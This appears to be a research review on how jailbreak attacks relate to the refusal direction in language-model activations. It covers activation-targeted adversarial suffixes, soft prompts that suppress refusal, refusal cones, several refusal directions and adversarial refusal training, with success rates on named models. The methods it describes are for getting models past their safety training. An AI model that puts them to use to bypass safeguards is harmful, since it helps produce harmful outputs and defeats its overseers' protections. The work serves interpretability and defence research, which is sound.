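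Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to the ordinary objective on Llama 3.2 1B. They made suffixes for 20 requests and tried every suffix on all 20. Without the reward, 552 of 40,000 combinations (1.4%) succeeded. The best weighting raised this to 855 (2.1%), but the heaviest weightings lowered the rate to about 1%. In a smaller test, a reward for orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000 at the lightest weighting and cut them to 2 at the heaviest.

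A small reward for lowering the projection therefore improved the attack, but a heavily weighted one made it worse than the ordinary attack. Perhaps the heavy weighting leads the search to suffixes that lower the projection but no longer make the model likely to start answering.

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for the objective. It replaces the ordinary objective entirely with one that rewards a prompt for moving from the average harmful request towards the average harmless one, within a two-dimensional plane that captures the main variation between the two sets. This follows the same idea as lowering the refusal direction, but it uses the model's final hidden states and ignores every dimension outside the plane. The paper used the HarmBench classifier to judge the results on 520 requests.

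| Model | Ordinary objective | Movement towards harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 41.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 26.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.3% | 80.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.6% | 98.9% |

These gains are large on four of the five models, and they count only answers that the judge considered harmful. They show that an objective based on internal activations can guide a search towards real jailbreaks. They don't show that reaching a low value of that objective is enough, because the judge also checked each answer that contained no refusal phrase during the search, and the search stopped if the answer was harmful. An attack therefore succeeded if the search passed through a working suffix at any point.

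Lin and colleagues used the same stopping rule for the ordinary objective, so the comparison between the two columns is fair. They introduced the rule because searches that ran too long tended to change the request in the prompt. In their example, the suffix is an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, which satisfies the objective but is useless to the attacker.

Their measurements on Llama-2 7B also show that the internal value and the outcome don't always match. The table gives the average distance from the harmless centre, measured along the line between the harmful and harmless averages. Plain requests start at an average of 85.0.

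| Objective | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.5 | 72.6 |
| Movement towards harmless | 24.8 | 32.6 |

For each objective, successful attacks ended closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. However, the attacks that failed under the new objective had moved further than those that succeeded under the ordinary one. If reaching 45.5 were enough for a jailbreak, most of these failures would have succeeded. The stopping rule contributes to this pattern, since failed searches run to the end and have more time to move, but they still ended with a low value and no jailbreak.

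The benefit also depended on the search method. With AutoDAN, which relies more on random variation, the new objective raised the success rate on Llama-2 7B only from 13.1% to 15.0% and lowered it on Gemma 7B from 59.8% to 46.2%. Lin and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's success depends more on chance discoveries than on steadily improving the objective.

### Copying an edit with text

Akar gave the search a more detailed target, the activations produced by an edit that subtracts the refusal vector at the template tokens after the request, in four layers. The search minimised the squared distance between these activations and those produced by the suffix at the same tokens and layers. In Gemma-2 2B, the resulting suffixes got the model to give harmful help only about half as often as the edit did.

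A suffix that copies an edit perfectly should do only about as well as the edit itself, so Akar applied the edit without a suffix, at four strengths.

| Strength of the edit | Judged harmful | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 22 (23%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| 1.0 | 11 of 22 (50%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| 1.5 | 11 of 22 (50%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| 2.0 | 9 of 22 (41%) | 17 of 22 (77%) |

The refusal edit produced harmful help on no more than half the requests at any strength, and at the highest strength both scores fell. The corresponding edit for answering in German worked on 90% of prompts, so the search for German suffixes had a much better target to copy.

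A suffix can succeed more often than the edit it is optimised to copy, because it also changes the activations in ways the edit doesn't. At strength 1.0, the suffixes removed refusal phrases from slightly more answers than the edit did. Any success beyond the edit's rate comes from something other than copying it.

Two findings suggest that imprecise copying is not the main difficulty. Mishra and colleagues proved that text almost never reproduces edited activations exactly, yet Akar's German suffixes succeeded almost as often as the edit they imitated, so a near-match can be enough. In Akar's runs where a larger model rewrote the suffix halfway through, the German and refusal suffixes ended roughly equally far from their targets but had very different success rates. Akar tentatively suggests that the refusal vector has more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving harmful help.

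Copying the edit more closely still helps somewhat. Doubling the length of the search raised the number of harmful answers from 6 to 7 of 22 in Gemma-2 2B and from 9 to 12 in Qwen3 1.7B. At the original search length, copying the edit produced more harmful answers than the ordinary objective in Gemma (6 versus 3) but fewer in Qwen (9 versus 11). With so few requests, neither difference between the objectives is reliable.

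### Later layers can rebuild the signal

If the projection onto the refusal direction is low in one layer, it may not stay low, because later layers can restore the refusal component using information that remains in other dimensions or at other tokens. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes a related effect called self-repair, seen in earlier ablation studies, in which later layers compensate for a component that researchers have removed.

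*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction in one layer with removing it in every layer, on 64 harmful prompts. The average log-odds that the model starts to refuse were 4.9 with no removal, −4.1 after removal at every prompt token in layer 15, and −12.6 after removal in every layer. The larger drop from removal in every layer is consistent with later layers restoring part of the signal.

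However, log-odds of −4.1 correspond to a refusal probability of only about 2%, so removing the direction in a single layer was enough to make refusal unlikely by this measure, as long as the edit covered every token of the prompt. The rebuilding of the direction in later layers therefore can't fully explain why a suffix fails after it lowers the projection in one layer, unless the signal at other tokens also contributes.

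The same study provides more evidence that covering every token matters. Disabling a selected set of connections inside the model lowered the log-odds to −9.7. Restoring only the layer-15 projection, at every prompt token, raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. On these prompts, one number per token in one layer could account for most of the effect.

Later layers can also undo a change that promotes refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) adds a harm direction in layer 10 of a multilingual model that routes each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. This made refusal words more likely in predictions read from that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Repeating the addition at each step while the model wrote its answer recovered refusal at a rate of 0.65.

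This experiment was designed to cause refusal rather than prevent it, and it used a harm direction in a single model, so it is indirect evidence about suffixes that lower the refusal direction. But it does show that a change in one layer can vanish before it affects the output, and that the same change can have an effect if it is maintained throughout the answer. Directional ablation is also applied throughout the answer, while an objective computed on the prompt does not constrain the refusal signal after the answer begins.

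### A suffix can't change the tokens before it

A token's activations can't depend on later tokens, so a suffix can't change the activations at the request's own tokens in any layer, no matter how long the search runs. If the harmful words produce a refusal signal there, the signal remains, and attention can still carry it to later tokens. Directional ablation removes the signal at the request's tokens too.

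The two broad objectives in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Layer and All, average over every token, including those of the request. The request's contribution is fixed, so the search can only reduce the contribution of the suffix and the tokens after it. A low average over those tokens wouldn't reproduce the conditions of the ablation experiment.

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) provides evidence that the earlier tokens matter. It transplants activations at different places in a prompt and measures how often the model then refuses. With narrow edits, transplanting at the token just after the harmful concept produced refusal rates above 0.6 in one model, compared with about 0.3 at the final token. When the edit covered the last six tokens, the refusal rate was slightly higher at the final position than at the earlier one. The test prompts were short, so those six tokens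 usually included the earlier position.

Refusal therefore arises at other tokens as well as the final one. But transplanting whole activations transfers more than the component along the refusal direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect depends on that direction.

Akar's comparison of two other objectives gives a similar result. Both aim for a chosen cosine similarity with the steering direction instead of matching whole activations. Gemma-2 2B gave harmful help on 1 of 22 requests when suffixes were optimised for the last token alone, and on 5 when they were optimised for all the template tokens after the request. These numbers are small, and with no suffix, Akar's four models each gave harmful help on between 1 and 3 of 22 requests.

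A prefix would avoid this restriction, because text placed before the request can change the activations at every token that follows. Akar tried this with the German edit in Gemma-2 2B. Prefixes optimised to copy the edit at the template tokens alone succeeded on 60% of prompts at the standard strength, but only 33% when they were optimised to copy it at the request's tokens as well. A target that covers more tokens is harder to match, so the extra coverage can lower the success rate. Akar didn't run this test for refusal.

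An edit that lowers the projection only at tokens the suffix can affect would be a fairer benchmark for a suffix than full ablation. If the edit made the model help with harmful requests but a suffix that reached the same projections didn't, the suffix's other effects on the model would probably explain its failure. If neither worked, the signal left at the request's tokens would be a better explanation. Akar's direct edit comes close to this benchmark because it leaves the request's tokens alone, and it worked on at most half the requests. But it subtracts a whole vector in four layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

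### Losing refusal without gaining help

A suffix can stop the model from refusing without getting it to help. The clearest example is Akar's cosine objective for the last token. Its suffixes removed refusal phrases from all 22 answers, which the phrase score alone would count as complete success, but the HarmBench classifier judged only one of the answers harmful.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2 9B into components and examines what replaces refusals when a component is removed. A language model sorted the answers into explicit refusals, deflections (which change the subject or reframe the request without openly refusing) and everything else. Removing one component in layer 31 reduced explicit refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Deflections rose to 15%, and the other 10% of answers were neither.

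For requests labelled as self-reference, removing a different component in layer 20 cut refusals from 65% to 40%. Deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and the remaining 10% of answers were neither. In both cases, most of the lost refusals became deflections. The edits removed only parts of the refusal direction, so ablating all of it could produce more answers that are neither refusals nor deflections. Such answers don't necessarily provide harmful help.

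Some attempts to remove refusal just damage the model. Kwon disabled attention layers to look for the ones responsible for refusal. Disabling the first layer eliminated every refusal phrase, but only because it broke the model. Disabling a layer in the middle left refusal at 100%. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, a suffix optimised for agreeable openings got a refusal-phrase score of 100% on the smallest Gemma 3 model, but the model had become incoherent. A search that rewards only a lower projection does not penalise suffixes with similar effects.

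The model may also still recognise the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised suffixes nearly always leave the harmfulness signal in place. If that signal still influences what the model writes, it would naturally lead to answers that avoid the topic. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the refusal direction often produces harmful help without any attempt to remove the harmfulness direction. Testing the explanation would require measuring both directions in suffix-attacked prompts and comparing those that led to deflections with those that led to harmful help.

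## What soft prompts show that text suffixes cannot

When a text suffix fails to jailbreak a model, the search may not have found tokens that lower the refusal projection far enough, or it may have found them and the low projection wasn't enough to make the model give harmful help. The Llama-2 results for suffixes that target the refusal direction fit both explanations.

Soft prompts largely rule out the first explanation, because the attacker adjusts the input vectors directly. Each input vector in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 entries, so a soft prompt of 20 vectors contains 81,920 numbers that can take any value. A text suffix of 20 tokens chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds only about 300 bits of information. With so much more freedom, a search over soft prompts can usually bring a single projection to a target value.

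*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) tests several defences against jailbreaks and finds that soft prompt attacks "essentially always succeed" against all of them unless the attacker can change only some of the entries in each vector, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B.

A soft prompt can also put the model into a state that no text would produce, so if the projection onto the refusal direction is low and the model rambles, the unusual input may be the cause.

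### Soft prompts that raise or lower refusal

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used soft prompts for defence. They began with ordinary safety prompts, which are written instructions to avoid harmful content, placed before the user's request. In eight 7-billion-parameter chat models, these prompts moved the activations for harmful and harmless requests in similar directions, towards refusal, so the models also refused more harmless requests. Llama-2, for example, refused 4% of harmless requests without a safety prompt and 21% with its official one.

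The researchers wanted a soft safety prompt that would move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. They found their refusal direction in three steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of the prompt, in the top layer, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with and without written safety prompts.
2. Reduce these activations to the four dimensions that capture the most variation.
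3. Sample 20 answers to each prompt, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from the four dimensions how often the model refuses.

The regression predicts the log-odds of refusal, and the refusal direction is the one in which these log-odds rise fastest. Unlike the difference-in-means direction, it comes from a comparison of refused and answered prompts, and from the top layer, which Arditi and colleagues excluded as too close to the output.

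Let d be the change in the predicted log-odds when the soft prompt replaces the written one. The main part of the training objective is:

loss for a harmful request = −log σ(d)

loss for a harmless request = −log(1 − σ(d))

Here σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which converts log-odds into a probability. If d is 2, the loss is 0.13 for a harmful request and 2.13 for a harmless one, so training pushes refusal up on harmful requests and down on harmless ones. The full objective also includes a term that helps keep harmful and harmless requests distinguishable and one that penalises changes outside the four dimensions.

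The table shows averages over the eight models for soft prompts that started from Llama-2's official safety prompt. MaliciousInstruct and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests. The first three rows show the share of requests that drew such an answer in 20 samples. The last row shows how often GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to ordinary instructions above those of an older OpenAI model. The 0.8% comes from *Prompt-Driven LLM Safeguarding via Directed Representation Optimization* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper.

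| Measure | No safety prompt | Written prompt | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 49.4% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.8% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Preferred answers to ordinary instructions | 65.9% | 62.5% | 63.5% |

The soft prompt led to fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than the written prompt. The refusal terms caused most of the drop in harmful answers. When Zheng and colleagues left these terms out, the models gave harmful answers to 10.0% of AdvBench requests, about as many as with the written prompt.

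The gain in refusals may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers counted an answer to a harmful request as a refusal whenever Llama Guard judged it safe, even if it was evasive or incoherent. This matters most for the version without the penalty on changes outside the four dimensions. That version produced even fewer harmful answers on AdvBench (1.0%), but the share of preferred answers to ordinary instructions fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. So a soft prompt can do very well on a refusal objective while making the model worse at answering ordinary instructions.

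For comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained other soft prompts on the same 200 requests to make the model reproduce example answers. The model did worse with these prompts. It gave harmful answers to 6.8% of AdvBench requests, and its answers to ordinary instructions were preferred 56.3% of the time. Training a prompt on internal activations can therefore work better than training it on output, at least for defence and with little training data.

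When adversarial suffixes made for Llama-2 were added to the AdvBench requests, the models gave harmful answers to 54.1% of them without a safety prompt, 13.3% with the written prompt and 3.1% with the soft prompt. The models had already answered 49.4% of these requests without any suffix, so on average the suffixes added too little for this to be a strong test of whether raising the refusal signal stops attacks.

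### The same method in reverse

Hu and Wang (2024), in *DROJ*, used the same method to find a refusal direction in Llama-2 7B, but with the opposite aim. They trained a soft prompt, placed before the request, to lower the predicted log-odds of refusal for both harmful and harmless requests.

With the soft prompt, the refusal-phrase score reached 100% on both AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, compared with 5% on AdvBench without it. Both figures use the most harmful of 25 answers to each request, so they don't mean every answer avoided refusal phrases. Plots of the activations show that the soft prompt moved requests away from the refusal direction, including ones that weren't in the training data.

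But when Hu and Wang read the responses, they found that the model often repeated the question without answering it. They didn't use a harm judge, so the share of responses that gave harmful help is unknown. A failure to reach the target probably doesn't explain the empty responses, since the plots show the intended movement and the refusals disappeared.

Hu and Wang then added a system prompt that asked the model to be helpful and contained no safety instructions. The refusal-phrase score on AdvBench fell slightly, to 98.5%. A partial reading of the answers suggested that many had become more useful, though some didn't make sense. Hu and Wang didn't test this system prompt without the soft prompt. Since Llama-2's behaviour depends heavily on its system prompt, it's unclear how much of the improvement required the soft prompt.

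They suggest that the answers may be empty because the soft prompt overemphasises agreement and distracts the model from the request. The choice of layer may also have contributed, since lowering a top-layer direction could remove the words that open a refusal without making the model more willing to help. Lin and colleagues also used the final hidden states and did get harmful help from text suffixes, but their search used a harm judge to check promising answers.

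A third possibility is that the soft prompt pushed the activations too far. Hu and Wang give their main objective as the average of log σ(d), which training minimises. Here d is the change in predicted log-odds compared with the request alone. This objective keeps improving at almost the same rate however low d goes, whereas the loss that Zheng and colleagues used for harmless requests levels off:

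| Change in log-odds (d) | Loss for harmless requests, Zheng and colleagues | Objective of Hu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 |

Going from −2 to −10 barely changes the first loss but improves the second by almost 8. Hu and Wang report a final value of 14.74, which their formula can't produce because log σ(d) is never positive. If the value is only missing a minus sign, the predicted log-odds of refusal fell by about 15 on average, enough to lower a 99.9% chance of refusal to about 0.04%.

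Such a large shift could take the activations well past those of ordinary harmless requests. Subtracting the refusal vector directly has a similar problem, and it damaged Llama-3 8B more than ablation did. Hu and Wang penalised changes outside the four dimensions, as Zheng and colleagues had, but that penalty doesn't limit movement along the refusal direction.

Scores for harmless requests would help separate these explanations. If the model also repeated harmless questions when it received the soft prompt, the prompt would be damaging its general ability to answer. If it answered them normally, some remaining tendency not to help with harmful requests would be a more likely cause. Hu and Wang plotted activations for harmless requests but didn't report how well the model answered them.

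This experiment is still the closest available test of whether lowering the refusal signal through the input is enough to jailbreak the model. It suggests that lowering the signal in this model's top layer doesn't reliably work, but it doesn't test the middle layers, where ablation and restoration have their clearest effects.

### Soft prompts optimised for the answer

A soft prompt can make a model give harmful help when its training objective targets the answer instead of the refusal direction. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues placed a soft prompt after each harmful request and trained it to make an agreeable opening more likely. They took the requests from HarmBench and judged the answers with its classifier.

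The attack succeeded on 100% of requests when it used a separate soft prompt for each one, both in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in Llama-3 70B. Two of the smaller models were trained with circuit breaking, a method meant to make them resist attacks. The text attacks GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR all had a 0% success rate on one of these two, a version of Llama-3 8B.

To get the 100% figure, Schwinn and colleagues checked the answer 20 times during training and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful. The final soft prompt alone could have a lower success rate. However, one soft prompt trained on half of the requests also succeeded on 91.6% of the other half in Llama-2 7B and 96.25% in the circuit-breaking version of Llama-3 8B.

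These answers were probably more substantial than those that Hu and Wang obtained, because the HarmBench classifier labels answers by their content. They were also more predictable to a language model than the answers without an attack. Schwinn and colleagues treat this predictability as a sign of quality, but it is weaker evidence than the classifier's labels because repetitive text is also predictable. They didn't check whether the harmful information was correct.

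These soft prompts came after the request, so, like a text suffix, they couldn't remove any refusal signal at the request's tokens. They still succeeded on every request, so a refusal signal at those tokens doesn't make a jailbreak impossible. It could, however, make one harder to achieve with text.

None of this shows whether the soft prompts lowered the refusal direction after the request. The main text of *Soft Prompt Threats* reports success rates, toxicity and predictability, but no measurement of a refusal direction. The attack may have lowered the projection onto that direction as a by-product, as many successful text suffixes do. It may instead have made the model so likely to begin by agreeing that it complied despite a high projection, as seems to happen with prefill attacks.

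### From vectors back to tokens

Turning a soft prompt into text by replacing each vector with the nearest token's input vector can undo the training. Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training moves a soft prompt vector from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.3). The new vector is 0.36 away from (1, 0) and 1.06 away from (0, 1), so the replacement moves it back to (1, 0).

Zheng and colleagues trained 24 soft prompts, one for each combination of eight models and three written safety prompts. When rounded to text using the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, only six differed from the original written prompt, and only slightly. Rounding the other 18 gives back the original prompt and loses everything gained by training.

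An attack can also succeed with vectors that still round to the original text. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) adjusted the vectors of the harmful request itself. Their attack outperformed three others on four models, according to a harm judge, yet rounding the vectors always recovered the original request. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* similarly found that successful soft prompts kept almost the same length and direction as the vectors they started from.

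Soft prompts that start from random vectors have no original text to return to. The tokens nearest to Hu and Wang's soft prompt didn't form a recognisable instruction, and some of them changed depending on how distance was measured. Hu and Wang don't report testing this text on the model. Schwinn and colleagues rounded their soft prompts to text, but the resulting prompts weren't effective attacks.

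An indirect method was more successful. A soft prompt made Llama-2 write text jailbreaks, which succeeded on 43.6% of new requests. Without the soft prompt, the model generally declined to write them. A successful soft prompt can therefore help an attacker find text that works, but that text need not affect the model's activations in the same way.

A soft-prompt result carries over to text only if it holds for every soft prompt. For example, if no soft prompt could jailbreak a model while its refusal projection stayed high, no text could either. In practice, that conclusion would still be uncertain, because failing to find such a soft prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

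Hu and Wang's empty answers don't meet that condition. They are evidence that a low value in the top layer is not enough for every input. But a text suffix that reached a similar value might keep the model in a more normal state and get a useful answer.

### The missing measurement

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no measurement of the refusal direction under soft prompts optimised for the answer. Such a measurement would be especially useful because the attack is so reliable and its objective has no term for refusal. Any consistent drop in the projection onto that direction would therefore have helped the soft prompt meet that objective or been a side effect of making the model comply.

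The experiment would need failed attacks as well as successful ones. Unrestricted soft prompts rarely fail, but researchers could create failures by limiting how many entries of each vector can change, as *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* does. They could also test soft prompts partway through their training. They should use only requests that the model refuses without an attack, and compare successes and failures on the same requests.

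For each attempt, researchers would record the projection onto the refusal direction at every layer and position, from the start of the prompt through the first several tokens of the answer. They would also need the length of each activation to tell whether the refusal signal is diluted or gone. Testing soft prompts made of random vectors would show how much of any change comes from unusual input alone.

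Each answer would then need to be labeled as refusal, harmful help or neither. If the projection were high for refusals but low for both other kinds of answer, lowering it would be enough to stop refusal but not to get help. If it stayed high throughout some harmful answers, those soft prompts would show that a jailbreak need not lower it. If it fell in every successful jailbreak, restoring it to each request's own values would help show whether the fall mattered.

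A more direct test of necessity would train soft prompts to elicit harmful answers while penalising any drop in the projection onto the refusal direction from its value on the plain request. If the prompts still succeeded almost every time, lowering the projection would be unnecessary for soft prompts. If they mostly failed, while an equal penalty on a random direction made little difference, that would be strong evidence that lowering it is necessary, because a search over soft prompts has far more freedom than any search over text.

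## How several refusal directions and robust training change the answer

Most of the experiments so far measured one refusal direction in each model. If a model has several refusal signals, whether a jailbreak must lower a particular one depends on how the model combines them.

### Three signals and three rules

Suppose a model has three refusal signals, a, b and c. Each is 5 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. The table shows how the model responds under three possible rules when an attack lowers some of the signals to 0.

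| a | b | c | "Any" rule: refuse if any signal is above 3 | "All" rule: refuse if every signal is above 3 | "Sum" rule: refuse if the total is above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Under the "any" rule, an attack must lower all three signals, so lowering a is necessary but not enough. Under the "all" rule, lowering any one signal is enough, so lowering a isn't necessary. An attack can leave a at 5 and lower b instead. Under the "sum" rule, an attack must bring the total down from 15 to 9 or less, for example by lowering two signals to 0 or one to −1.

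The effects of ablation and addition depend on the rule. With the "any" rule, ablating *a* doesn't stop refusal, but adding 5 to *a* makes the model refuse a harmless request. With the "all" rule, ablating *a* stops refusal, but adding 5 to *a* doesn't cause it. With the "sum" rule as set here, neither edit changes the response.

Arditi and colleagues' direction passed both tests. One of three equal and independent signals couldn't do that under any of these rules. Either one signal is much stronger than the others, or the signals are connected, so that removing one also lowers the rest.

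Refusal directions may overlap, so that ablating one also lowers the projection on another. Suppose a model refuses whenever the activation's projection on either v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) or w = (0.8, 0, 0.6) is above 3 (the "any" rule). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.64, and the activation (5, 0, 0) has a projection of 4 on each. Ablating v changes the activation to (1.8, −2.4, 0), whose projection on w is only 1.44, so ablating v alone stops refusal. Ablating the shared direction (1, 0, 0) instead brings both projections to 0.

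### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They adjusted a vector until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it barely changed the answers to harmless requests.

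They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone consists of every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), for example, the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The aim is for every direction in the cone to control refusal.

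To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it, ablated them one at a time, and used a judge model to score the answers. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. But the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

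The difference-in-means direction is therefore one of many that can pass the ablation and addition tests. An attack that leaves activation along that direction high may still have lowered it along another direction that affects refusal. Any claim about "the refusal direction" needs to specify the extraction method as well as the model.

A model with a five-dimensional refusal cone may not have five separate refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Orthogonality guarantees only that ablating one direction leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged at the point of the edit. Later layers compute their outputs from the edited activation, so the projection can change there.

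A "low" projection can also be hard to define for the orthogonal direction. At the layer and token used to compute the difference-in-means vector, the average harmful and harmless activations differ only along that vector. Their projections on any orthogonal direction are equal, so there is no average difference for an attack to reduce. Ablating the orthogonal direction still works, presumably because ablation also acts at other layers and tokens.

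### Directions that don't affect each other

Wollschläger and colleagues introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, to find more clearly separate signals. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They penalized such changes in their search and found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other.

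Ablating each of these directions jailbroke the models more often than ablating a random one, but each new direction worked less often than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several at once raised the success rate with every direction added, and the rate first exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction at four directions. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

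This pattern is closest to the "sum" rule, because each direction seems to contribute part of the refusal. Under a strict "any" rule, ablating one independent direction would not reduce refusals, and under a strict "all" rule, ablating a second would add nothing. But requests vary in how strongly they trigger each signal, so a mixture of rules could produce a similar average.

Text can also lower these other directions. Wollschläger and colleagues ran the usual suffix search with an added reward for lowering one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes lowered it considerably and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. They reported measurements only for this new direction, so we don't know whether the difference-in-means direction stayed high. The search also rewarded an agreeable opening, which can lower the difference-in-means direction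 as a by-product. If the difference-in-means direction had stayed high, the result would be strong evidence that a jailbreak doesn't need to lower it.

The researchers found all of these directions by searching with the same example answers and refusals, which they had generated by editing the difference-in-means direction. They note that this may have limited how distinct the new directions could be.

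### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for instance because the question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 groups of requests. The groups cover several kinds of harmful content, professional advice, missing information, requests that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

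In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of refusal directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. The directions for harmful content were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

Adding the directions had much more uniform effects. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. Whichever direction the researchers added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Llama-3 8B refused at least 88% of the harmful prompts with ten of the directions and 65% with the one for incomplete requests. Qwen 7B refused at least 93% of the harmful prompts with ten of the directions, but still refused only 50% with the one for incomplete requests.

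Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single shared control that mainly changes how a model refuses. For example, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some of the directions for harmful content produced moral judgments. However, most of the refusal rates are near 100%, where a strong and a very strong effect look the same, so similar rates don't show that the directions work through the same mechanism.

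The directions differed more under ablation. The table shows how many refusals of prompts that should be refused each edit removed.

| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 groups | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

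The direction from mixed requests was by far the most effective in Llama and Gemma. This fits an "any" rule with overlapping signals, as in the example with v and w. Under this rule, adding one direction can cause refusal, ablating one may leave the others high enough to cause refusal, and ablating their shared part lowers them all. A second analysis with sparse autoencoders supports the idea of a shared part, because it found a small core of features common to all 11 groups and others specific to one or a few.

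The low figures for general safety are hard to reconcile with Joad and colleagues' own statement that ablating this direction makes refusals collapse in the harmful-content groups. Both can be true only if requests from those groups make up a small part of the pool behind the table. The figure for Llama is also far below the result of Arditi and colleagues, whose ablation removed nearly all of the same model's refusals of harmful requests.

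If a jailbreak has to lower anything, it is most plausibly the part that the refusal directions share. A direction computed from one narrow group of requests may miss much of that part. A direction computed only from harmful requests may explain little about why a model declines an incomplete question.

### The same signal in many layers

Redundancy can also mean that one signal appears in many layers. In a 2026 replication on Llama-3.1 8B, the experimenter compared three forms of ablation on 100 harmful requests:

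- Removing the layer-12 direction from every layer.
- Removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction from that layer.
- Removing each layer's own direction everywhere except layer 12.

The shares of answers without a refusal phrase were 97%, 97% and 98%. The experimenter read the remaining answers and found that they complied but contained a word from the phrase list. Layer 12 had produced the strongest single-layer effect, but leaving it unmodified made no difference.

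The replication supports the view that no single layer is essential, but it doesn't show that each layer has an independent refusal signal. If a refusal component enters at layer 12, the edit at layer 13 can remove it before later layers use it. If a signal at any one layer were enough to trigger refusal, the model could still have refused with one layer left unedited, but it didn't in this replication.

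The forms of ablation differed in strength. A score based on how likely the model was to open with a refusal fell to −3.67 when the experimenter ablated the layer-12 direction throughout the model, but only to about −1 with the other two methods. So a direction from one layer can work better across the model than each layer's own direction. The experiment covers one model. It has no harm judge, so its success rates measure only the loss of refusal phrases.

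For a claim about jailbreaks, this means that "the" direction could come from several layers.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Researchers can also change how a model combines its signals. The basic method is to remove the refusal direction during refusal training, so that the model has to rely on other signals to refuse.

This training could have two results. The model might keep using the original refusal direction and gain another that can trigger refusal independently. Lowering the original would then still be necessary, but no longer sufficient. Or the model might rely entirely on a new direction. Lowering the original would then be neither necessary nor sufficient, but lowering the new one would be both. To distinguish these results, researchers need to recalculate the refusal direction after training and ablate it as well as the original.

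Yu and colleagues call their version refusal feature adversarial training. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and removed the refusal direction from the activations about half the time. Because training changes the activations, they recalculated the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also included 5,000 ordinary requests, and 150 harmless ones that sound dangerous, to discourage the models from refusing everything.

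The table shows attack success before and after training, averaged over three harm judges. The last row uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Measure | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.4% → 7.6% | 41.1% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 5.2% |
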